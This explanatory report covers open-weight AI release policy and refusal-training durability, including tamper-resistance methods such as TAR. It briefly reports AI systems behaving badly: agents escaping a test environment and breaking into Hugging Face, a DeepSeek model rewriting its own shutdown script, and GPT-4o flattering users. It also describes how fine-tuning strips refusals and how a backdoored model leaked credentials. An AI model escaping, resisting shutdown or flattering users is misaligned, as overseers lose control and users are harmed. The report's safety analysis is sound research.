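# Can open-weight AI models be released more safely? Built-in refusals, external testing and audit access

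## What changes when a model's weights are published

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic with a very long list of numbers, called weights. The weights begin as random values, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Whatever the model has learned, such as French grammar or organic chemistry, is stored in them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that running it takes at least eight data-centre processors, worth roughly $200,000 in total, while a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1, with 8 billion weights, runs on a personal computer.

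A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own servers and let people send requests over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude. Such a model is called closed-weight, or hosted. The developer can instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025.

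### How a model learns to refuse

Immediately after its main training run, a model only continues text. If a user types the start of a dangerous recipe, the model will complete it as readily as a bread recipe, provided it learned both from its training data. Refusal training comes after the main run and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers usually do it in two steps.

In the first step, writers or another model prepare example requests, each paired with the reply the developer wants. An ordinary question is paired with a helpful answer, and a request for help poisoning someone with a short refusal, perhaps with a pointer to safer information. Training on these pairs changes the weights so that the model gives similar replies to similar requests.

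The next stage is preference training. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person or a second model marks the better one. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a scoring model, which gives each reply a score *r*. In the usual set-up, the chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of three points means about 95%. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly. Comparisons are good for teaching the model which requests to refuse, because judges can mark down both a reply that helps to build a bomb and one that declines to explain how a fire extinguisher works.

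Both steps change how the model responds, but neither reliably deletes the information it has learned. Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers from universities, companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In data filtering, the developer therefore removes hazardous material from the training data beforehand, so that the model never learns it.

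### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Refusal training and data filtering both affect the weights themselves, so a downloaded copy retains their effects, at least at first. Most of the other protections around a commercial chatbot are filters, monitoring and account rules that the provider applies on its own servers. These provider-side safeguards are not included when someone downloads the weights.

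Several developers publish filters alongside their models, including Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and IBM (Granite Guardian), but the person running the model decides whether to switch the filter on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such add-ons as trivial to disable but still worth having, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give product builders a starting point. Casper and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a technique as a distinctively open-weight safeguard only if users cannot trivially turn it off, which rules out output filters.

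Publishing a model's weights also changes who is responsible for safeguards. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA issued joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models themselves. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the two firms warn that provider safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" and advise companies to supply their own input filtering, output moderation, rate limits and human oversight. This is reasonable advice for a bank with a security team, but it does not stop a user who runs the model themselves to get harmful answers.

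### One request, two routes

A case from May 2026 shows the difference. Anthropic's systems received a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes what followed.

Anthropic's terms already barred users in some regions, but the request came through an intermediary platform that bypassed the restriction. A classifier, an automated filter for dangerous biology, then blocked it. Had the classifier missed it, Claude's refusal training would have been another barrier. Anthropic investigated and found a link to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. It banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks,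 and used lessons from this and four similar cases to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic said of the scientists in these cases that it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

Hosting the model gave only partial protection in this case. The operator came back with new identities, and the intermediary platform had a fallback that sent prompts Claude rejected to other models with looser safeguards. Sophisticated attackers also got past safeguards in testing about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

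Suppose the same person had typed the same request into an open-weight model on their own computer. They need no account, so there is no regional check to evade and no identity to ban. No classifier screens the request unless they have installed one. The first safeguard is the training built into the weights, and the model may well refuse. The user can then rephrase the request as often as they like without anyone counting the attempts, or resort to tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity to weaken its safeguards. If the model complies, no output filter checks the answer and no investigator sees a log of it. The answer may still be poor if the developer filtered the relevant science out of the training data.

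Closed control is a provider's continuing power to monitor, filter, patch or withdraw a model it hosts, or to cut off a user. Anthropic used several of these powers in the chikungunya case. Once someone downloads a model, its developer has none of these powers over that copy.

### Modified, unobserved and beyond recall

Casper and colleagues base their survey on three features of open release: people can modify the models arbitrarily, use them without oversight, and spread them irreversibly. Most of the later disagreements concern one of these features.

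Modification usually means fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small, chosen set of data. A law firm could use it to adapt a model to contracts, and people also use it to remove refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have openly shared thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Modification can also harm innocent users. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When they ran that copy inside a coding tool, the trigger caused it to reveal the project's credentials. A company that downloads a model from a third party may not be getting the one the developer tested.

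When nobody can observe how a model is used, it is harder to gather evidence as well as to enforce rules. A hosting company can count how often users ask for help with malware, but nobody can do that for copies on private machines. Researchers therefore struggle to measure how widely open models spread, how people use them, and what harms and benefits result. Confident claims about real-world effects, whether good or bad, deserve some suspicion.

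Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases from 2025 to compare the recall of hosted and open-weight models. After an April update to the hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not similarly withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can slow a model's spread by taking down the download page, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

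One response is staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps, for example from monitored hosted use to downloadable weights, and watches for trouble at each step. This delays publication of the weights, which still can't be undone once it happens. Staged release seems to be rare, or at least rarely documented. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found that none mentioned it.

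### What open weights are good for

The same features also bring benefits. A hospital can run patient records through a local copy without sending them to another company, since nobody monitors that copy. A researcher can rerun an experiment on the same model next year because nobody can withdraw or silently update it. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy and stability among the advantages of local hosting, along with unrestricted freedom to adapt the model and, for some uses, lower long-run costs.

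The European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Revolut's figure does not separate the effect of open weights from the effect of choosing a cheaper model.

Publishing weights also helps independent researchers. Outsiders can mostly just send requests to a hosted model and read its replies, but with the weights they can look inside the model, retrain it and test how it behaves under pressure. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Defenders against cyberattacks sometimes need the weights as well. According to Philip Rathle, a technology executive quoted by Cybernews, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in the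 summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. He says Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones.

Publishing weights may also make customers less dependent on a few firms. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights keep customers from becoming locked into one supplier, and that concentrating AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by early August, many of which sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models. The letter offers no measurements, and it concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

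The benefits and dangers of publishing a model's weights depend on who can run the model. If the hardware costs $200,000, many students and criminals cannot afford it, though they can rent computing power. Some people who misuse an open model would have done the same thing with another model or a library. The added risk of a release is therefore the risk it creates beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones.

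### Open weights are not open source

People often call these models "open source", which overstates how open most of them are. The source code of ordinary software lets a programmer see how a program works and change it. Weights let someone run and alter a model, but they do not show what data the developer used or how the training went.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and all the training data they may legally share. They must describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as medical records. PBS reports that many developers favour a stricter rule, under which a truly open-source model must include its training data. In the initiative's trial assessments, OLMo,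 from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, met the definition. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because of missing components, incompatible licences or both.

An outsider who has only a model's weights can test the model for dangerous biological knowledge, but cannot read the training data to check whether the developer filtered it as claimed.

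### Three measures for a safer release

Refusal training is meant to reduce the risk from people who ask for something harmful but have neither the skill nor the patience to alter the model, and from products that would otherwise produce harmful text by accident. It is attractive for an open release because it comes with the weights and requires nothing extra from the user. Its value against a determined user depends on tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to disable the safeguards while keeping the model useful.

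In external testing, people outside the developer evaluate a model before release. This addresses a different danger, that the developer publishes something more hazardous than it realises or cares to admit. Outsiders caught the GPT-4o fault after release, which was soon enough for a hosted model but would have been too late for an open one. Ordinary tests measure the model as the developer ships it, so they miss what it can do after users change it. To address this, the developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test before release, training the model towards harmful capability to see how far it can be pushed. Outsiders can then review the result. Of the ten language-model families whose reports Casper and colleagues read, only gpt-oss came with published tests of this general kind. Developers of the other nine may have run such tests without reporting them, but outsiders have no results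 to examine.

Audit access is the access to weights, data, documents, logs or staff that lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Publishing the weights gives everyone one part of this access, but only once the release can no longer be stopped. The model's behaviour is a weak guide to the rest. In guidance covered by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute rate full-access audits and careful selection of training data among the most important techniques for open-weight models, though they present their ratings as best guesses. They see the purpose of an audit as measuring the risk accurately enough to inform the decision whether to release. Auditors therefore need the weights before the public gets them.

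## Three positions on releasing capable models openly

Developers of capable models have to decide whether to publish the weights, and governments have to decide how far to leave that choice to developers. The governments' decision became urgent in the United States in July 2026, after the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of their cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which can cheaply pass on some of a stronger model's abilities.

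On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which presents openness as a way to make AI safer. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models are hard to safeguard and that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory testing. A third position is to decide on release model by model. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argued for this on 31 July, and DeepSeek adopted such a policy on 3 December.

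### Openness as a way to make AI safer

The letter first appeared with 25 signatories, including the chip maker NVIDIA, the model developers Meta and Mistral, the security firm CrowdStrike, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and non-profit organisations such as the Linux Foundation. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the only developer of frontier models to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's list of signatories also included Amazon, SpaceX and the research group EleutherAI.

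The signatories admit that open weights "carry real and distinct risks". They argue that prohibition is the wrong response, because openness also reduces risk.

Part of their case is that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. For example, a hospital's security team may want to know whether an intruder with a capable model could reach patient records. If the team has a similar model on its own machines, it can stage the attack on a copy of the hospital's network, see where the model gets in and fix the weakness. The team could use a hosted model for this only if the provider allowed it, and the provider's filter may not be able to distinguish a rehearsal from a real attack. If Philip Rathle's account is right, Hugging Face had trouble getting suitable access when it was defending itself in the summer of 2026.

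Openness also lets more people look for faults. Microsoft and its co-signatories compare open models to open-source software, where outsiders can study the code, report a weakness and propose a repair. They say this transparency can be more secure than secrecy. University groups, rival firms and amateurs can probe the same open weights and publish what they find, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. Thinking Machines Lab, which is more cautious about release than the signatories, says researchers understand how shallow refusal safeguards are only because they could study open weights directly.

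The signatories expect a broad community to develop better safeguards over time, because the people who find a fault can also work on fixing it. Access to a model's weights lets a team retrain it for defence. Thinking Machines Lab mentions that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by the US military's research agency, DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

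The signatories dispute that closed models are safe by default. Attackers can breach a provider's servers, and customers can misuse a hosted model. A few dominant closed models also become the single points of failure that the signatories warn about in their letter.

The signatories therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model. They support rigorous benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But they want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", and warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. They ask the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also want it to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrow legal and commercial rules that don't restrict ordinary distillation.

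Many of the signatories would profit from these policies. Shepard (2026), writing in *Fortune*, notes that open-weight models could spread AI worldwide and so increase chip sales for firms like NVIDIA. Cloud companies can rent out the machines that run open models, and companies that build applications can pay less for the models they use.

OpenAI and Google are a different case, because both depend on selling access to closed models. OpenAI's position is particularly unclear. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two firms as jointly opposed to advocates of open models. After OpenAI signed, The Decoder reported that it was said to be still lobbying against open weights. The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence of how many believe the safety argument.

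### Dangerous capabilities need continuing control

In his reply, which Anthropic published on its website, Amodei first rejects the charge that the company wants open-weight models banned to protect its business. He says Anthropic has never advocated such a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

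Amodei is concerned about models that have dangerous capabilities. Someone might use a powerful model to carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, or the model might have serious alignment problems, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. He thinks open weights could make these risks worse because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to an open model or monitor its use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. His argument applies to models from any country, including China.

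Publishing a corrected version would not solve the problem. If a model gives real help with a biological weapon, the people its developer is most worried about have no reason to switch to safer weights.

Even so, Amodei sees no use in stopping American companies from running Chinese open models, since people who plan such attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban would shield American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his goal.

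Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This has little to do with open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. To prevent this, he wants tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He says chip controls would also help a little with misuse, because they would make it harder to train powerful models beyond the reach of American law. According to The Decoder, critics reply that export controls mainly stimulate China's own chip industry.

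For misuse and alignment problems, Amodei proposes mandatory testing before release. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, would be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He speaks favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible, at least for biological weapons, because preventing biological attacks is in China's interest too.

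He thinks that whether open models pose more risk, and whether developers can reduce it, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He does not assume that these models will fail. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that may make open-weight models safer.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter. He accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and he also wants targeted rules on distillation. But he disputes two of its safety claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases.

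Biology is Amodei's main example. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defenders would then have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or treatment. He expects that to take several years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to get Covid-19 vaccines into use quickly. Giving both sides the same model would not make them equal, because much of the defender's work happens in clinics, factories and supply chains. In computer security, a defender can sometimes answer an attack with a software patch, so an argument from one field may not apply to the other.

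Amodei sets no pass mark for his tests and does not say outright that a model that fails should stay on its developer's servers, but his reasons support that conclusion. If a model has a dangerous capability and nobody can make a published copy safe, the remaining ways to limit misuse are to keep the model under closed control or not to release it at all.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells access to hosted models and, according to Axios, is approaching a possible trillion-dollar IPO. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say more scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. A crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic's models from imitation. But Amodei's testing rule would apply to Anthropic's own models, and he opposes the ban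 that would most directly remove its cheaper Chinese competitors from the American market.

### Deciding model by model

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that has released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, accepts part of each argument. It wants strong open models because people who do a job know best what AI should do for them, and should be able to shape their models directly. Every model also reflects the assumptions of the people who trained it, which open weights let others inspect and change.

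But the company also takes misuse seriously. It cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attack code without human guidance. An open model that strong could help defenders find and patch flaws first, but it could also help attackers break into large numbers of unpatched machines. The company considers the net effect uncertain and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately would be unsafe.

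Its rule is to choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. That requires evidence about which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. It also requires evidence about how prepared the world is, including whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress.

Because of that second requirement, the right decision about the same model can change over time. For example, if a model is good at breaking into a common brand of hospital equipment, publishing it today would expose every hospital that owns the equipment. Publishing the same weights a year later may be much less dangerous if the manufacturer first gets private access to the model, fixes the flaws it finds and installs the updates.

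Staged release is meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses before the public can exploit them. Vetted defenders might get hosted access first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access. Defenders might then get hosted fine-tuning, adapting the model with their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access, but the provider can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and cut people off.

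Vetted safety researchers could meanwhile get white-box access to examine the model's internals and study how it fails under controlled conditions. Monitored access for the general public would show how people try to misuse the model while the provider can still respond. Publishing the weights would come last, if at all. Thinking Machines Lab says the stages are not a fixed sequence that has to end in open weights.

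The company recognises that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare, but that each expansion of access also increases the number of people who can misuse them. Releasing slowly has a drawback too, because AI improves so fast that the lessons may be out of date by the time defenders apply them.

When deciding whether to release Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab mainly considered how much risk it would add beyond existing open-weight models. After internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a worst-case fine-tuning test, it judged that a material increase in risk was unlikely. A model that is no more knowledgeable than its rivals can still make harm easier if it is simpler to customise or can also work with images and sound, so the company considered those features too.

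Thinking Machines Lab has not settled some important parts of its method: what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, when to stop, and how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. The lab also has a commercial interest in the proposal, because its Tinker service offers hosted fine-tuning, the stage it proposes to add between ordinary hosted access and open weights. A ban on open models would also hurt the lab, because it publishes them.

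### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy is closer to a set of working rules. Safety reporting had been rare among Chinese developers. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models.

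DeepSeek had also seemed committed to publishing everything. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even the company's most powerful models would be open, according to Аргументы и факты's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. The December policy makes that promise conditional. DeepSeek says it is keeping to open weights and does not regard openness as a risk in itself. In its view, the question is usually how and on what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to.

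The policy covers four risk areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological threats
- harmful manipulation, such as large-scale persuasion and deception
- loss of control, including a model that copies itself or improves itself without human direction

DeepSeek compares a new model's capability in each risk area with that of the strongest available open-weight model and the leading closed model. The new model is at L1 if it is less capable than the open model, at L2 if it matches or exceeds the open model but is less capable than the closed one, and at L3 if it matches or exceeds the closed one. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes these levels in detail.

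At L1, DeepSeek can host the model and publish its weights under its standard procedures. Publishing an L2 model requires a red-line analysis, which assesses how close the model comes to a risk level the company considers unacceptable. DeepSeek must also take steps to reduce the risk, test the model without guardrails, consider a phased release and get approval from its ethics committee. At L3, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless the red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin and the company documents it. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes the safety margin as the gap between the unacceptable level and the risk that remains after protective measures.

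This example uses an invented model called Heron and assumes that testers can score each capability out of 100. Real decisions would be less clear-cut, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | Heron | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 71 | 64 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 33 | 45 | 62 | L1 |
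| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 58 | 65 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 36 | 44 | 59 | L1 |

Heron's average score is 51.5, slightly below the strongest open model's 52.75. If DeepSeek used averages, Heron would be at L1 and could be released for download straight away. But separate ratings for each area put it ahead of the strongest open model at cyberattacks and ahead of even the leading closed model at manipulation. A single L3 rating triggers the strictest conditions.

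DeepSeek approves hosting and download separately, so it might put Heron on its own website, behind filters and monitoring, while still deciding whether to release the weights. For the download decision, its evaluators test the model again with the server's filters switched off, because a downloaded copy would run without those filters. Because of the cyber rating, DeepSeek has to reduce the risk and consider releasing Heron in phases.

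The manipulation rating requires a safety margin. Suppose DeepSeek's red line is the ability to run a nationwide deception campaign with little human help. Heron might write very persuasive messages but lose track of the campaign after a few days. The reviewers could then judge that Heron falls well short of the line, record their reasons and send the release to the ethics committee. If Heron could nearly sustain the campaign, the reviewers would have no margin to document, and DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private.

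DeepSeek could then delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular capabilities, according to Inc. Russia. Suppose DeepSeek retrains Heron and the model's manipulation score falls to 60. That is between the strongest open model's 58 and the leading closed model's 65, so Heron is now at L2 for manipulation and no longer needs to meet the L3 condition.

Other companies' releases also affect the levels. If a rival published an open model that scored 75 for cyberattacks, Heron, which scored 71, would move from L2 to L1 in that area even though Heron had not changed.

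Accounts of the policy differ on when DeepSeek tests models without guardrails. ChinaTechNews and the Chinese commentator 硬件档案馆 (2026), in *DeepSeek设伦理委员会管开源，真能管住AI的安全风险吗？*, report that it will do so before any open-weight release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 mentions the requirement only for L2. If it applies only there, an L1 model might be released after being tested only with guardrails.

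A provider's filters can greatly change test results. About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Testing only the filtered service would have underestimated how often a downloaded copy might do this.

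Even so, these accounts describe a test that removes the server's filters but leaves the model's refusal training in place. A user who downloads the model can tamper with that training too. DeepSeek's test is therefore milder than a worst-case fine-tuning test, such as the one Thinking Machines Lab ran on Inkling.

The commentator 硬件档案馆 reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The commentator expects this mix to balance the model team's wish to publish quickly against the security team's wish to minimize risk. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases.

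But they all work for the same company, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the document as an internal policy. DeepSeek says that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still developing. It has promised that each future release will come with a statement naming the risks it evaluated and explaining why it published the model, but it has not committed to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its strongest models. Outsiders may therefore learn that DeepSeek found a safety margin without being able to check how it reached that view.

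DeepSeek has commercial reasons both to keep releasing its best models openly and to stop. Open weights did much to make it popular after it released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that let businesses use and modify the model freely. Closing its best models could therefore send customers to Alibaba or Moonshot AI. But keeping those models on its own servers could bring in money, because corporate customers who wanted them would have to use DeepSeek's hosted service.

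### Common ground and four disputes

None of these companies wants a general ban on open-weight models, and none claims that a developer can take back weights it has published. They would probably agree about releasing a modest new model weaker in every dangerous area than models people can already download. The letter's signatories would welcome it, Amodei would exempt it from testing if it were weak enough, Thinking Machines Lab would see little added risk, and DeepSeek would place it at L1.

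Heron would divide them. The signatories would probably want it published unless someone had demonstrated that it does harm. Amodei would require tests before release, and might want it to remain hosted if they went badly. Thinking Machines Lab would give it to defenders first and widen access as evidence came in. DeepSeek would look for a safety margin, and its own staff would decide whether there was one. Behind these different answers are four disputes:

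- Whether safeguards last after release. Amodei doubts that developers can apply effective guardrails to open weights, while the letter's signatories expect a large community to build better ones. Thinking Machines Lab considers refusal training shallow and is more interested in whether developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, which it calls an open research question.

- What tests can show. Amodei would let pre-release tests settle whether an open model is too risky. Thinking Machines Lab considers testing essential but calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do in the real world. The answer may also depend on how hard the testers try to remove the safeguards, and on whether they work for the developer.

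- Which comparison counts. DeepSeek measures a model against the strongest open and closed models, and Thinking Machines Lab asked mainly what Inkling would add to the open models already available. Amodei wants tests for particular dangers. A model could look acceptable by comparison with its rivals and still be dangerous, especially if the rivals are dangerous too.

- Whether inspection can replace control. The signatories think that many independent examiners can make an open model safer than a closed one that few people can study. Amodei stresses that finding a fault does not give anyone the power to withdraw the copies that have it. Thinking Machines Lab would let vetted researchers look inside a model while the provider still controls it, so that they could report a serious fault before the weights were public.

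## Whether built-in refusals survive in released weights

To test whether safeguards last after release, researchers have tampered with models that refuse harmful requests and measured how harmful their replies become. So far the results support Amodei's doubts about guardrails on open weights. Ordinary refusal training fails quickly, and most of the defences meant to strengthen it have failed when other people tested them.

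### Why refusal training is easy to undo

Refusal training leaves most of the information in a model intact. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a neighbour's house still contains information about how locks work, which it needs to help a trainee locksmith. To get the break-in instructions, someone only has to make the model less likely to refuse.

Fine-tuning can remove refusals quickly. At each step, the computer runs a small batch of examples through the model, measures how far the replies are from the ones the trainer wants, and adjusts the weights slightly. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone even the best safety training within dozens of steps. The same is true of unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton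 University and Google, 2025) reports that deleting a few parts of the network can also remove refusals. If such small changes are enough, refusals probably depend on a small part of what the model has learned.

People can also weaken refusals by accident. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on thousands of contract questions and helpful answers might also make it more willing to help with a break-in. Several research teams have found that harmless training data can have this effect.

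Unlike data filtering, built-in refusals leave dangerous knowledge in the model, and they have to keep working even when people can change any of its weights.

### How TAR trains against tampering

One approach is to attack the model during training, so that it learns to withstand attacks after release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method of this kind called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. For refusals, it works like this:

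1. The developer starts with a model that already has ordinary refusal training.
2. The computer makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it for a few dozen steps, as an attacker would.
3. It measures how harmful the copy has become and calculates which changes to the weights would make the copy refuse more.
4. It runs ordinary text through the original model and calculates which changes would keep that model useful.
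5. It applies both sets of changes to the original model, discards the copy and begins again with a new attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this cycle 100 times for refusals. Written as a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that give the lowest value of:

λ_TR × [average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights an attacker produces by modifying θ. L_TR penalises harmful behaviour in the attacked copy, and L_retain penalises lost usefulness in the model before any attack. The developer sets the two λ values to decide how much each penalty counts. Because L_TR is measured only after the attack, even perfect refusals do not reduce it if tampering removes them.

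An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Version A of a model has an average harm penalty of 0.8 after the simulated attacks and a usefulness penalty of 0.1. Version B is harder to corrupt but less useful, with penalties of 0.4 and 0.3. If both λ values are 1, A's total is 0.9 and B's is 0.7, so B is better under TAR, which minimizes the total. If the developer cares more about usefulness and raises λ_retain to 3, A's total becomes 1.1 and B's becomes 1.3, so A is better.

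In step 3, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It calculates which correction would help the attacked copy and applies the same correction to the original. This is an approximation, because a small change to the original weights would also alter the course of the attack. Tracing that effect through all of the attack's steps would take a lot of computing power.

The choice of harm penalty matters a lot. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues used a form of preference training, so the penalty falls as the attacked copy comes to favour refusals over harmful replies. They also built a version of TAR to suppress dangerous knowledge. In that version, maximising the attacker's training error disrupted only the first few steps of the attack before the attacker quickly recovered. Training the attacked copy to be uncertain about the next word eventually held up throughout the simulated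 attack.

The usefulness penalty has two parts. One is the model's ordinary error when it predicts the next word of harmless text. The other measures how far the numbers the model computes internally while processing that text have moved from their values before TAR began.

TAR helped refusals only a little and made the model much worse at conversation. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The 63.9% figure comes from the developers' table of results, but their text gives 61.7%. TAR also reduced the model's score on a ten-point test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3.

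The knowledge version did much better in its developers' tests, which used multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. Guessing would score 25%, and the model without a defence scored 70.5%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with four other defences averaged between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over the biological, chemical and cybersecurity versions.

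### Other ways to strengthen refusals

Several other defences change the model's internal activity. A request for a poison recipe produces different patterns of activity from a request for a bread recipe. Representation rerouting trains the model to produce patterns for harmful material that are unlike the original ones, which should leave it unable to continue coherently. The training also aims to keep the patterns for harmless material the same as before. RepNoise pushes the harmful patterns towards random noise. CRL builds on rerouting by training the model to keep harmful and harmless patterns far apart.

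These defences are meant to keep a model from being useful for harmful tasks even after someone removes its refusals. But the knowledge may still be in the weights, with only the model's usual way of accessing it disrupted. Further training could then restore that access or establish a new way to access it.

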